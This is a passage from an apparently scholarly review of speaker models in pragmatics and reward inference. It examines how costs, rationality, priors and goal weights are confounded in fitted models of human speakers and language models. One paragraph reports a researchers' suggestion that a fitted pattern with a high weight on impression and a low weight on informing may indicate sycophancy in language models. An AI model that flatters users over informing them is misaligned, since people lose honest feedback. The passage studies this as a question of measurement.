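They also construct a small example in which the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring the goal. Restated with messages, the example has two goals that are equally likely beforehand, each with one message that only speakers with that goal use. Speakers with either goal may also send a vague message. Of nine observed messages, three come from speakers with goal 1, and one of those is vague. The other six come from speakers with goal 2, and two of those are vague.

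A model that puts the vague message's rate at one third for both goals matches the data exactly. Under this model the message is uninformative, so the speaker's actual goal gets a probability of 1/2 each time someone sends it. A second model wrongly puts the rate for goal 2 at two thirds. It makes the nine messages only a quarter as likely as the first model does, but it gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3 after the vague message, and two of the three people who sent that message did have goal 2. The second model therefore gives the nine correct goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

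The inaccurate model does better because the prior was also wrong. The prior treated the goals as equally common, but six of the nine observations came from speakers with goal 2. Overstating how often those speakers are vague happened to compensate for this. With a correct prior, the accurate model would have done just as well. In the first table, a wrong rationality parameter likewise canceled the effect of a wrong cost. Developers who correct only one of two such errors can make their assistant worse.

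### Messages the assistant wrongly thinks were available

An assistant also needs a list of the messages its user could have sent, and the list can be wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

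Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The person picked the best route from one set, but the robot assumed it was the best from a different set. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot used the wrong set. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so at least half of the errors of each type did no harm.

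Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's set contained every route the person had considered plus a better one they hadn't. It was 2.06, and 24.7 in the worst case, when the person had also considered routes missing from the robot's set. In that case, the person's best available route could be the worst one in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

A user who never thinks of mentioning step-free access is in a similar position to the shopper. This user in effect faces an infinite cost C and never states the wish, however strong it is, but the assistant assumes an ordinary cost Ĉ. Each booking without a request further lowers the assistant's estimate of how strong the wish is, so in this case more data makes the error larger.

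Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, because this makes the most harmful mistakes less likely. That wouldn't protect the forgetful user, because the assistant's list of options is already too long. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later applies the same framework to six kinds of feedback, including descriptions of what is good or bad. It defines a choice set for each kind, and each set is another assumption about what the person could have said.

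An option the person never considered is the closest these experiments come to a misjudged cost, but it covers only the case where the cost is infinite. In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment, descriptions took more work to select than instructions because there were more of them. The researchers removed this difference in effort by cutting the list of descriptions from 30 to 16.

Experimenters could test the cost term directly by giving participants wishes of known strength, charging them for each extra word, and changing the charge without telling the AI. If the speaker model is right, raising the charge by 1 should lower the AI's estimate of every wish, strong or weak, by 1. If the estimates of strong wishes fell by a different amount, the charge would also be changing how carefully people choose their words.

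## Fitted speaker models that explain the same speech by different goals

When an experimenter tells people what to communicate, a modeler can estimate their costs and rationality from the messages they choose, even if the experiment doesn't charge them for words. The results of several such experiments depend heavily on what else the modeler counts as part of a message's value.

### Saying more than the listener needs

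Suppose a screen shows a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, and a speaker has to point out the small blue one. "The small pin" is enough, yet people often write "the small blue pin". *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which speakers added color 79% of the time when size was enough, but added size only 7% of the time when color was enough.

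Here we know that the speaker only wants the listener to pick the right pin, so something other than an interest in color must explain the extra word. An assistant that didn't know this goal might take the word as a sign that the speaker cares about color.

If words have exact meanings, low rationality never makes speakers say "small blue" more often than "small". Both messages single out the pin, so both have a message value of 0. If words also cost nothing, the two messages are equally likely at every α. A low α does make speakers more likely to send the inadequate message "blue".

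A cost near zero has the same limit. The color word would need a negative cost to reach 79%, with αΔC at about −1.3, while a redundant size word would need an αΔC of about +2.6. Those two costs would fit both rates exactly. A negative cost is implausible as a measure of effort, as Degen and colleagues note, because it implies that the longer phrase takes less effort than the shorter one. It is less strange as a salience prior, since colors may come to mind first.

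Their own explanation is that words fit objects to different degrees. In their worked example, "small" fits a small pin with a score of 0.8 and a big one with 0.2. "Blue" is more precise, scoring 0.99 for a blue pin and 0.01 for a red one. The score for "small blue" is the product of its two words' scores. A literal listener picks the right pin with probability 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". At α = 30, this slight advantage makes the speaker choose "small blue" 79% of the time. For the big red pin, adding "big" to "red" lowers the listener's probability from 0.57 to 0.52, and the speaker adds it only 7% of the time. The example matches both rates without any cost.

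In this explanation, speakers use redundancy to guard against misunderstanding. A restaurant customer who asks for "a ground-floor table with step-free access" may be doing this, since a ground-floor room can still have a step at the door.

However, the example needs no cost only if the listener exponentiates each score before rescaling the results to add up to 1. This reproduces the published figures, but the paper's formula rescales the scores directly, which gives 0.67 and 0.80 for the small blue pin, and 0.98 and 0.99 for the big red one. Under that formula, an extra true word never makes the listener less likely to choose the right pin, because it multiplies that pin's score by at least as much as any other pin's. A speaker with no costs would therefore include a redundant size word at least half the time, so getting down to 7% requires a cost. An α of about 23 with a ΔC of about 0.12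 reproduces both rates. The same choices and word scores can thus imply that extra words are free or costly, depending on how the listener turns scores into probabilities.

### Three experiments and their fitted costs

Degen and colleagues tested their model with an online game in which one player described a marked object to a partner through a chat box. In the first experiment, 58 pairs played with objects that differed in size and color. Players added redundant color words more often than redundant size words, and they added redundant color words more often when more of the other objects differed in color from the marked one.

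The effect of the surrounding objects is the better evidence against explaining redundancy by cost alone. With exact meanings, "small" and "small blue" would be equally informative in every scene, so the log-odds between them would always be −αΔC. A salience prior would also stay the same across scenes. Cost alone could still explain the effect if cost depended on the scene, which is plausible. Other researchers have suggested that speakers looking at a varied display name obvious features because it is harder to work out which feature distinguishes the object.

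In the second experiment, 61 pairs described food in usual and unusual colors. They mentioned the color of a blue banana more often than that of a yellow one, even when there was no other banana. People in a separate study had rated the yellow banana 0.98 and the blue one 0.42 for how typical each was of the word "banana". A listener who hears only "banana" is therefore less likely to think of the blue one, so the color word is useful.

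The third experiment studied the choice between nouns such as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". The three fitted models gave quite different results:

| What speakers chose | Fitted α | Fitted cost (αΔC) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to add size or color | 31.4 | 0.02 for size, 0.03 for color |
| Whether to name an object's color, its type or both | 13.7 | None in the best model |
| How specific a noun to use | 19.8 | 2.69 across the full range of noun lengths |

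Degen and colleagues used Bayes factors to decide whether the second and third models needed a cost. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data, each averaged over the model's prior on its parameters. In the third experiment, the Bayes factor in favor of including a cost was 2.8 × 10⁷⁷. In the second, the best model had no cost, and the Bayes factor favoring it over the same model with fixed costs was 5.7 × 10²¹. But when the model took its word meanings entirely from the typicality ratings, the version with fixed costs was favored by a factor of about 7.

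The first and third experiments used the same players in the same session, with their trials mixed together. Adding a color word seems to have had almost no cost for these players, yet they were less willing to write long nouns such as "chihuahua" than short ones such as "pug". If the costs of color words and long nouns both measured typing effort, we would expect them to be more similar.

One possible reason is that the first model estimated its word scores from the same messages as its costs. Speakers' preference for color words could then have raised the score for color instead of lowering its cost. The prior also required costs to be zero or more, so the model could not represent this preference as a negative cost. The third model took its word scores from separate ratings, so the preference was less able to affect them.

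The fitted α values are no easier to interpret as a trait of the speaker. The value of 19.8 may reflect the prior's upper limit of 20, as in the study by Gates and colleagues. The size of α also affects how large the cost looks. Dividing 2.69 by 19.8 gives a cost of only 0.14 nats across the full range of noun lengths, but because α is so high, that small cost cuts the odds of choosing the longest noun by a factor of about 15.

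### Polite speech and the weights on competing goals

A player describing a pin has one simple goal, but someone giving feedback on a friend's poem may have several that conflict. The modeler has to decide which to include.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave 202 people short stories, such as one where Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each story stated Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants picked her reply from eight options, which combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann had both goals and the poem was bad, they chose more negated replies, such as "It wasn't terrible".

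The full model gives each reply a net value of

ω_inf × log L(s | u) + ω_soc × E[hearts | u] + ω_pres × log L(φ | u) − C(u)

Here L is a listener who knows that Ann may be softening the truth. The first term is larger the better her reply conveys her real opinion, s. The second is the number of hearts the listener will expect after hearing the reply, so it is higher for praise whether or not the poem deserves it. The third is larger the better her reply conveys φ, the mixture of honesty and kindness she wants to project. C(u) is the cost of the extra word in a negated reply, and α multiplies the whole expression. The three weights ω represent how much Ann cares about each goal.

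Yoon and colleagues also fitted models with fewer goals. For participants told that Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the weights were:

| Goals in the model | Informing | Kindness | Impression | Variance explained, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Informing and impression | 0.64 | – | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Informing and kindness | 0.54 | 0.46 | – | 0.92 |

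All three rows describe the same choices by the same people. Removing kindness from the model nearly doubles the weight on informing and lowers the variance explained by only 0.01. Comparisons between groups can change too. In the full model, informing had less weight when Ann wanted only to be kind (0.25) than when she had both goals (0.36). Without the kindness term, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.64.

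### What the Bayes factors settle

Yoon and colleagues reply that variance explained is a poor way to compare these models. Participants almost never chose certain replies, and a model can score well just by predicting those zeros. The Bayes factors separate the models much more clearly, favoring the full model over the one without kindness by about 69,000 to 1 and over the one without impression by tens of billions to 1.

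These figures already include a penalty for the full model's extra flexibility, because a model that could have fitted many other patterns gives a lower average probability to the one that occurred. The full model was also the only one to predict a strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when Ann had both goals and the poem deserved zero hearts. Yoon and colleagues had developed the model through a series of similar experiments, but they registered the final comparison in advance, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the new data.

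This is good evidence that the simpler models leave out something important, but it doesn't show that 0.36 is how much people really care about informing. A Bayes factor only ranks the models being compared. The seven models here differed in the speaker's goals but made the same assumptions about cost, so the comparison didn't test whether negation has a cost.

If two explanations predict the messages equally well, the messages can't make a Bayes factor favor one over the other either. The Bayes factor then reflects only the priors, as did the assistant's conclusion about whether the regular customer's wish was strong or mild.

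The priors in the politeness model limited α to between 0 and 20 and the cost of negation to between 1 and 10. This ruled out a cost near zero, such as Degen and colleagues found for extra adjectives. Even the minimum cost of 1 is large compared with the benefits in the model. With the full model's weights for speakers who have both goals, raising the listener's estimate by three hearts adds 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 to the utterance's utility. To offset the minimum cost through information alone, the utterance would have to add 1/0.36 = 2.8 nats, making the listener about 16 times as likely to guess Ann's opinion.

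For an awful poem, "wasn't terrible" is less informative than "terrible", so the impression term has to make up for the lost information and most of the cost of negation. The fitted weight on impression might have been smaller if the prior had allowed lower costs. But a constant preference for negation couldn't replace the impression term entirely, because participants' use of negation varied with both the poem's quality and Ann's goals.

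Theorists can also disagree about whether the same pressure is a cost or a goal. Some earlier game-theoretic accounts of politeness gave utterances a social cost, such as lost status or a debt to the other person. Yoon and colleagues suggest that these costs might follow from the speaker's wish to be kind and to make a good impression.

### Why the weights add up to 1

The weights in each row of the table add up to 1, apart from rounding, because the modelers require them to. This is a normalisation, since for a given imagined listener, α and the cost can offset any change in the overall size of the weights. A weight of 0.36 is therefore informing's share of the total, and it doesn't measure how strongly the speaker cares about informing. To work out that strength we would also need α, but the article reports the weights without the fitted α or cost.

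The weights also depend on the units. The model measures information in nats and kindness in hearts. If we counted half-hearts instead in the model with only those two goals, the weights on information and kindness would change from 0.54 and 0.46 to 0.70 and 0.30. For the same imagined listener, we could adjust α and the cost to keep every prediction the same. We therefore can't conclude from the original weights that speakers cared slightly more about informing than about kindness.

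The same problem affects the weight on impression, which was between 0.44 and 0.62 in all three conditions. Yoon and colleagues take these high values to suggest that managing the listener's impression was central to people's choices. The drop in the model's performance without the impression term is better evidence for this.

Using one α for all three conditions forces the total weight to be the same whether Ann wants to be informative, kind or both. If conflicting goals made participants choose less consistently, α should fall when she wants to be both. Because α can't fall in that condition alone, the fitted weights would have to change instead, and we could mistake this for a change in what the speaker wants.

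### "Not good" and "not bad"

Cost and goals are also rival explanations of how people understand negation. Listeners usually conclude that a talk was bad if someone says it "wasn't good", but they are less inclined to conclude that it was good if someone says it "wasn't bad".

The difference might come from cost. If negative adjectives are harder to use, a speaker who still says "wasn't bad" probably means something less simple than "good". Or it might come from concern for face, a person's public image. Saying "bad" can reflect poorly on the speaker or hurt someone else, so "wasn't good" is a gentler way to say it, but speakers rarely have a reason to avoid saying "good".

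Jeong, Potts and Degen compared these explanations in *Is the asymmetry in negative strengthening the result of adjectival polarity* by changing which quality was desirable. Their 231 participants read stories in which, for example, a speaker wanted someone's driving to be fast or, in the reversed version, slow. A cost on "slow" should have the same effect in both versions, while concern for face should reverse the difference between "wasn't fast" and "wasn't slow". The difference largely disappeared in the reversed version, which neither explanation predicts on its own.

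Jeong and colleagues then built a model with both a cost and a concern for face. It predicts how strongly the listener will think the adjective applies, so a lower number means an interpretation closer to the opposite adjective:

| Extra cost of "slow" | Value of speed | After "wasn't fast" | After "wasn't slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 (usual version) | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | −1 (reversed version) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
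| 0 | −1 (reversed version) | 0.42 | 0.39 |

With a cost on "slow", the difference disappears in the reversed version, as it did in the experiment, but it changes direction if the cost is removed. Jeong and colleagues conclude that both explanations are needed, but they set these numbers by hand instead of fitting them to the data. When they gave speed a value of −5 in the reversed version, to mirror the usual value, the difference changed direction even with the cost. They suggest that −1 works better because people still think of fast driving as generally good, even if a carsick passenger would prefer to go slowly.

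That is plausible, but the same freedom also helps the explanation without a cost. If neither adjective has an extra cost and the listener's priors are symmetrical, "fast" and "slow" are mirror images in the model. Giving speed a value of 1 would then produce 0.39 and 0.42, the bottom row's figures swapped, and a value of 0 would produce no difference. A model based on face alone could therefore match the overall pattern if speed was desirable in the usual version and neutral in the reversed one.

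Participants' other answers count against this. When asked how much the speaker cared about being honest and being positive, they rated "fast" as relatively more honest in the reversed version, which suggests they saw speed as undesirable there. These answers are evidence about the speaker's goals that doesn't come from how participants interpreted the negated adjectives.

### Fitting the politeness model to language models

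*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the politeness model to AI systems as speakers. The researchers gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similar stories, with opinions on a scale from one to five stars, and had them choose among the same eight descriptions. Some of the models reasoned before answering. When the prompt gave no particular goal, φ was about 0.2 higher for these reasoning versions. In the politeness model, a higher φ means that the speaker aims to appear more informative and less kind.

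Murthy and colleagues use a net value that has the three weighted goals but no cost. They explain in an appendix that the language models were choosing from a list, so the effort of producing a longer phrase seemed irrelevant. This is reasonable if cost means effort, since each answer is a single letter. But a cost can also stand in for a salience prior, and a language model may favor certain phrases because of its training. If the fitted model has no term for this preference, the preference will affect the inferred goals.

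The effect is easy to calculate in a simpler case. Suppose a language model chooses between "was terrible" and "wasn't terrible", and cares only about informing (weight 0.7) and making an impression (0.3), with α = 4. For a bad cake, the longer phrase loses 0.5 nats of information, and for a mediocre cake it gains 0.5. In both cases it gains 1 nat of impression value. The log-odds of the longer phrase are

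Bad cake: 4 × (0.7 × −0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = −0.2

Mediocre cake: 4 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 2.6

Now suppose the language model also has a preference for longer phrases that adds 0.6 to both log-odds, or a preference for shorter ones that subtracts 0.6. A researcher who fits a model without this preference will infer:

| Actual preference | "Wasn't terrible", bad cake | "Wasn't terrible", mediocre cake | Inferred α | Inferred weight on informing |
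|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 93% | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| Longer phrases | 60% | 96% | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Shorter phrases | 31% | 88% | 3.4 | 0.82 |

The errors arise because information value depends on the quality of the cake, while impression value depends only on the phrase. A preference for longer phrases also depends only on the phrase, so it shows up in the fitted model as extra concern for making an impression. The product of α and the weight on informing stays correct, at 2.8. But because the weights must add up to 1, the extra concern for impression raises α and lowers the weight on informing. The kindness term also depends only on the phrase, so the preference could show up there in the same way.

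Across all eight phrases, the impression and kindness terms probably couldn't reproduce a preference for length exactly, so part of that preference would worsen the fit. How much of it would change the weights instead depends on the phrases and the language model.

Murthy and colleagues report a mean α of 3.52 for Anthropic's models, 4.78 for OpenAI's and 6.19 for Google's. Google's models may choose more consistently according to the three goals, but some of the difference could come from preferences for particular phrases. The researchers suggest that a pattern including a high weight on impression and a low weight on informing may indicate sycophancy, but a preference for negated phrases would also push the weights in that direction.

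The patterns did appear when they prompted the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. A constant preference for certain phrases wouldn't explain that change. Comparing one model's responses to different prompts is therefore safer than comparing different models, as long as the prompt doesn't also change the model's phrasing habits.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, while training them on human or AI feedback. The fitted values changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the type of feedback or training method. These results may reflect changes in the models' goals, but they could also partly reflect a change in how often the models used negated phrases.

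Some of the reported differences between people and language models could also come from using two versions of the speaker model. The human weights come from Yoon and colleagues, who assumed that negation costs at least 1, while the weights for language models come from a version in which it costs nothing. In the cake example, assuming a cost of just 0.1 for the longer phrase would change the inferred weight on informing from 0.70 to 0.63 for the same choices. The move from hearts to stars also changed the scale on which the model measures kindness.

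Murthy and colleagues tested their fitted values by predicting held-out responses. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. The fitted model therefore captures something about the responses, but this is weak evidence that the weights are right. In the cake example, the model without a preference term fits every row perfectly, including the two for which its inferred weights are wrong.

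A parameter recovery test would be more informative. Researchers simulate speakers whose weights they know, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check whether it recovers the same weights. Murthy and colleagues don't report one in the paper or its appendix, although they acknowledge that reliable inference may be difficult with a model this complex. Some of the simulated speakers would need to prefer longer or shorter phrases. If they all followed the cost-free model exactly, the test could succeed without showing what happens to the fitted weights when a real speaker has preferences that the model leaves out.

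## How human listeners divide the explanation

Human listeners face the same problem as these researchers, often with a single message as evidence. Experimenters usually study one possible explanation of a message at a time. They change how much a message costs, or how capable its sender seems, and check whether listeners interpret the same words differently.

### Words with prices

The simplest way to make sure listeners know a speaker's costs is to announce them. Rohde, Seyfarth and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating with Cost-based Implicature*, had 10 pairs of people play a game about three flowers and three trees. The sender saw which object to communicate and chose a word, losing the number of points shown beside it. Both players could see what every word cost. Each gained 85 points if the receiver picked the right object. If not, the sender had to send another word and lose points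 again. Every object had its own name, but some names cost much more than others. The ambiguous words "flower" and "tree" cost 80 points each.

| Object | Price of its own name | Sender used the ambiguous word | Receiver then guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip or pine tree | 280 or 250 | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Daisy or palm tree | 120 | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| Rose or apple tree | 60 | 4.6% | 37.5% |

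Senders mostly kept the ambiguous words for objects with expensive names, but they could have done this without expecting receivers to think about prices. A sender could try "flower" for the tulip and pay for "tulip" only if the receiver guesses wrong. Even if the receiver guesses at random, this costs 267 points on average, compared with 280 for saying "tulip" at once. For the daisy, the same gamble costs 160 points, compared with 120 for saying "daisy".

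The receivers' guesses are better evidence that people take someone else's costs into account. As the game went on, they increasingly took the ambiguous words to mean the objects with the most expensive names. But they also learned after each guess whether they were right, which taught them how their partner used the words. A receiver hears the same "flower" whichever flower the sender means, so if all receivers had followed one fixed rule, the three success rates in the table would add up to 100%, but they add up to 149%. The figure for the objects with the cheapest names must come from few trials, but the total suggests that "flower" meant different things in different pairs, or at different points in a game. Five pairs settled on a consistent use of the ambiguous words, while two were still struggling when their 20 minutes ran out.

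### Words that take effort

People aren't told the cost of each message in ordinary conversation, so Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, used typing effort as the cost. Their participants learned a few words of an invented language, each naming one feature of a creature, and spelled them out by clicking letters on a screen.

On the important trials, participants might see a robot and a monster, both in red hats, and receive the word for "red hat". A sender who meant the robot had more reason to use this word than one who meant the monster, because the specific word for the robot was longer than the one for the monster. Listeners should therefore choose the robot more often as the word for it gets longer.

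The researchers first tested 48 people on a language with no word for "robot". These listeners chose the robot 66% of the time. On harder trials, which required two steps of the same reasoning, they chose the intended creature 50% of the time. That was not significantly better than when two creatures were identical and they could only guess.

Another 240 people took part in the experiment on effort. For 48 of them, every word had three letters. The other 192 learned one word with four letters and one with six. They chose the intended creature significantly more often when the word the sender had avoided had six letters than when it had four. The difference between the two groups was in the predicted direction but wasn't significant. So the evidence that listeners considered effort comes from a small difference in their choices when the avoided word had three extra letters rather than one.

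It's also unclear whose effort the participants considered. Before interpreting any messages, they sent some themselves, with a small bonus for finishing within a minute. Degen, Franke and Jäger measure cost by participants' own preference for shorter words. A cost estimated this way could include habit as well as effort. A listener who remembers disliking a six-letter word may also assume that nobody uses it, without thinking about the sender's effort.

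### A prediction about cost that people didn't confirm

In *Testing counterintuitive predictions about cost-based inferences in learning*, Prasertsom, Smith and Culbertson looked for a less obvious effect of cost. Suppose you watch someone use a short word for apples five times and a long word for oranges five times. According to the RSA model, you should think the long word is more likely than the short one to also mean the other fruit.

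The reason is that cost can explain why a speaker avoids a long word but not why they choose it. Take α = 1 and an extra cost of log 6, about 1.8, for the long word:

- If the long word could mean either fruit, the speaker would still use the short one for 92% of apples, because the long word would be both vaguer and more costly. The probability of doing so five times in a row is 0.67.
- If the short word could mean either fruit, the speaker would use it for most oranges too, and would choose the long word for only 25% of them. The probability of doing so five times in a row is 0.001.

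A learner who starts with no preference between the possible vocabularies should end up assigning a probability of 0.401 to the one with an ambiguous long word and 0.001 to the one with an ambiguous short word. If the words had equal costs, both probabilities would be 0.104.

To test this, Prasertsom and colleagues showed 80 people exchanges between "Jack" and "Jill". Jack sent either "gow", which took one second to appear, or "zopekilariki", which took six. Participants predicted whether Jill would reply with an apple or an orange. Once they had learned the pattern, Jill began giving both replies to one of the words, which was the long word for half the participants and the short word for the rest.

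Participants who already suspected that the long word was ambiguous should have been less surprised when it turned out to be, and so should have responded faster. Instead, they were about 50 milliseconds slower on average. Participants' ratings of how likely different dictionaries were to be correct did not clearly support the prediction either.

The reaction times are weak evidence against the model because the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% credible interval, leaving aside a fixed minimum response time, runs from about seven times faster to seven times slower. Participants may also have relied on their experience of real languages, where short words tend to have more meanings than long ones.

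Prasertsom and colleagues suggest that people may not reason about cost at all when learning what words mean. They also question whether communication games are evidence of such reasoning, since players could get similar results by trying the lower-cost word first and using a higher-cost one only if it fails. In the flower game, that strategy saves points even with a partner who guesses at random.

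### Doubts about the speaker's ability

A listener who knows that all messages take the same effort can still doubt that the speaker chose well. In Mayn, Loy and Demberg's *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, each message was a picture of a color or a shape, but senders had no picture for "square" or "blue". On a typical trial, participants saw a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and received the message "red". A careful sender who meant the triangle would have sent "triangle", so "red" suggests the square.

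The researchers told 40 participants that an adult had sent the messages and 39 that a four-year-old had. Participants divided 100 points among the objects to show which one they thought the sender meant. The adult group gave the square (or its equivalent on other trials) an average of 70.8 points, and the child group gave it 57.3. When a message fitted only one object, both groups gave that object nearly all the points. Participants therefore trusted the child to send a true message, but not necessarily the best one.

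In a second experiment, with 160 people, the descriptions of the two senders were more similar. The regression estimates imply a gap of about 7 points on ambiguous trials, compared with about 13 in the first experiment.

Mayn and colleagues model a listener who is unsure what kind of speaker sent the message. With probability λ, the speaker always sends the best message. Otherwise, the speaker picks any true message at random. Both kinds of speaker send "red" for the square, because nothing else is available. For the triangle, only the random speaker ever sends "red", and does so half the time. The listener therefore expects "red" for the triangle with probability (1 − λ)/2, and Bayes' rule gives

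P(square | "red") = 1 / [1 + (1 − λ)/2] = 2 / (3 − λ)

A listener with complete faith in the speaker (λ = 1) should give the square all 100 points. One with no faith at all (λ = 0) should still give it 67, because a random speaker has two ways to describe the triangle and only one way to describe the square. Lowering α to 0 in the ordinary speaker model also gives 67. The child's average of 57.3 is below this minimum, so no value of λ can explain it.

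### Listeners who don't do the calculation

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues told participants that the sender was a simple computer program that picked a true message at random, so nobody had to guess how capable it was. The right answer was 67 points. Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one consistently gave an answer close to that in the first half of the experiment. In both halves, at least 65% answered about 50, as if the message carried no information beyond its literal meaning.

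Some participants then practiced listing every message that was true of each object. They reached 95% accuracy, but in the second half only three of the 38 people in this group gave answers near 67, compared with two of the 41 who had no such practice. So most of those who practiced could tell which messages were available but still didn't use that information to interpret the one they received.

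To estimate how much people trust a speaker, a researcher also has to make assumptions about the listener. If listeners follow Bayes' rule, the adult's average of 70.8 points implies λ = 0.18, which is very little trust. If they instead average 100 points for a careful speaker and 50 for a random one, weighted by how likely each kind of speaker seems, the adult's rating implies λ = 0.42 and the child's implies λ = 0.15. The averages combine people who answered about 50 with others who answered close to 100, so these values of λ may not describe a typical participant.

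The participants' explanations suggest that the child may also have considered only some of the messages. One participant thought there was a 25% chance that the child had "operated entirely off color". Unlike a child who chooses at random, a child who thinks only about color never considers "triangle", so that message in effect has an infinite cost. "Red" would then be equally likely for the square and the triangle, and a rating of 50 would be correct. Someone who gives that rating may doubt how carefully the child chose, doubt that the child considered every message, or not be thinking about the child at all. Only nine of the 79 participants in the first experiment mentioned doubts about the speaker's ability.

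Listeners make allowances for non-native speakers' omissions, and this also affects trust. Mayn and colleagues describe research by Ip and Papafragou in which native speakers who said too little lost more trust than non-native speakers with limited proficiency, apparently because the native speakers' omissions seemed deliberate.

### Learning how one person talks

Listeners can also learn about a speaker from experience. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed people videos of an adult telling a child about her chances of getting a gumball in the color she wanted. When 60% of the gumballs were that color, a cautious speaker said that she "might" get one, while a confident speaker said that she "probably" would.

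After 20 videos, participants predicted what the same speaker would say about machines with other proportions of gumballs. Those who had watched the cautious speaker expected "might" over a wider range of chances. In this first version, the cautious speaker had said "might" more often than "probably", so participants could have just learned which word the speaker preferred. The difference remained in a second version in which both speakers used the two words equally often. In a third experiment, participants took "might" and "probably" to mean a higher chance when the cautious speaker said them. Each experiment recruited 80 people, of whom 61, 65 and 78 passed the attention checks.

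Participants could have learned both a word's threshold, which is the lowest chance at which the speaker considers it true, and its cost, which here covers any reluctance to use the word, whether from effort or habit. Both affect interpretation. If a speaker uses "almost certainly" for chances above 95%, "probably" usually means something lower. But if the speaker dislikes saying "almost certainly", "probably" could mean anything up to 100%.

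Schuster and Degen simulated listeners who could revise their beliefs about thresholds, costs, both or neither. The table gives R², a measure of how closely each simulation matched participants' average ratings (1 is a perfect match):

| Beliefs the simulated listener revised | Predicting words | Predicting words after equal exposure | Interpreting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.746 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
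| Costs | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.885 |
| Thresholds | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| Both | 0.815 | 0.875 | 0.927 |

Measured by R², the model that revised only thresholds did best in the first experiment, about as well as the model that revised both in the second, and worse in the third. But in all three experiments, the data were more probable under the model that revised both, by a factor of at least 10¹¹⁶. Schuster and Degen trust this second comparison more, partly because R² does not account for uncertainty in the models' predictions.

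The direction of the odds is probably right, but their size is misleading. The researchers calculated the odds for the first two experiments by drawing 10 simulated word choices from each rating and counting them all as data. With one draw per rating, the exponents would be roughly a tenth as large. The case for revised thresholds is strong because it doesn't depend on which measure we use, but the case for revised costs is less secure.

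The fitted costs also show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Someone who says "might" about a 60% chance may think "probably" requires better odds, or may be reluctant to say "probably". The model attributed the choice partly to each. Even when both speakers had used the words equally often, the model estimated that "might" was less costly than "probably" for the cautious speaker.

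None of the simulated listeners could revise their beliefs about the speaker's rationality or goals. Schuster and Degen acknowledge that a speaker may have aims besides being informative, such as encouraging the child. A listener who thought the speaker had such an aim might discount an optimistic "probably" without changing their view of what the speaker thinks the word means. The experiments show that people learn a speaker's habits, but they don't test whether people can distinguish those habits from the speaker's goals.

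### Language models as listeners

An assistant similarly needs to learn when it can fill in what a user leaves out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game where language models follow instructions to build with colored blocks. Some instructions leave out a color or a number. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" next to them, a listener would naturally assume that the two blocks should also be blue.

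One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only if the natural assumption is correct. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out details just as often, in 12 of her 20 instructions, but the assumption is correct in only four of those 12. The model receives the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn the difference.

In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after building. In another, they could ask a question before building. The table shows how they responded to incomplete instructions:

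| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Made the natural assumption (Pia / Lisa) | Questions asked (Pia / Lisa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 98% / 79% | 0.25 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 88.8% / 70% | 11.75 / 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 92.4% / 92.4% | 8.5 / 9.5 |

GPT and Gemini became less confident with Lisa and more often abandoned the natural assumption. Claude hardly reacted to the difference between the speakers. All three stayed confident about complete instructions from either speaker, so they didn't simply stop trusting Lisa. Human participants in a related study lowered their confidence more than any of the models did. GPT's responses changed over time much as theirs did, but Gemini remained distrustful after the speaker changed from Lisa to Pia, which was unusual among people.

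None of the models made good use of questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5, so asking was worthwhile only if the chance of guessing correctly was below 75%. That chance was 33% with Lisa and 100% with Pia. On the 24 incomplete instructions, a model that otherwise built correctly would earn 180 points by asking only Lisa, 120 by always asking, and 80 by never asking. GPT almost never asked, even though its confidence ratings in the other experiment had reflected Lisa's unreliability more than any other model's. Gemini almost always asked, whoever was speaking.

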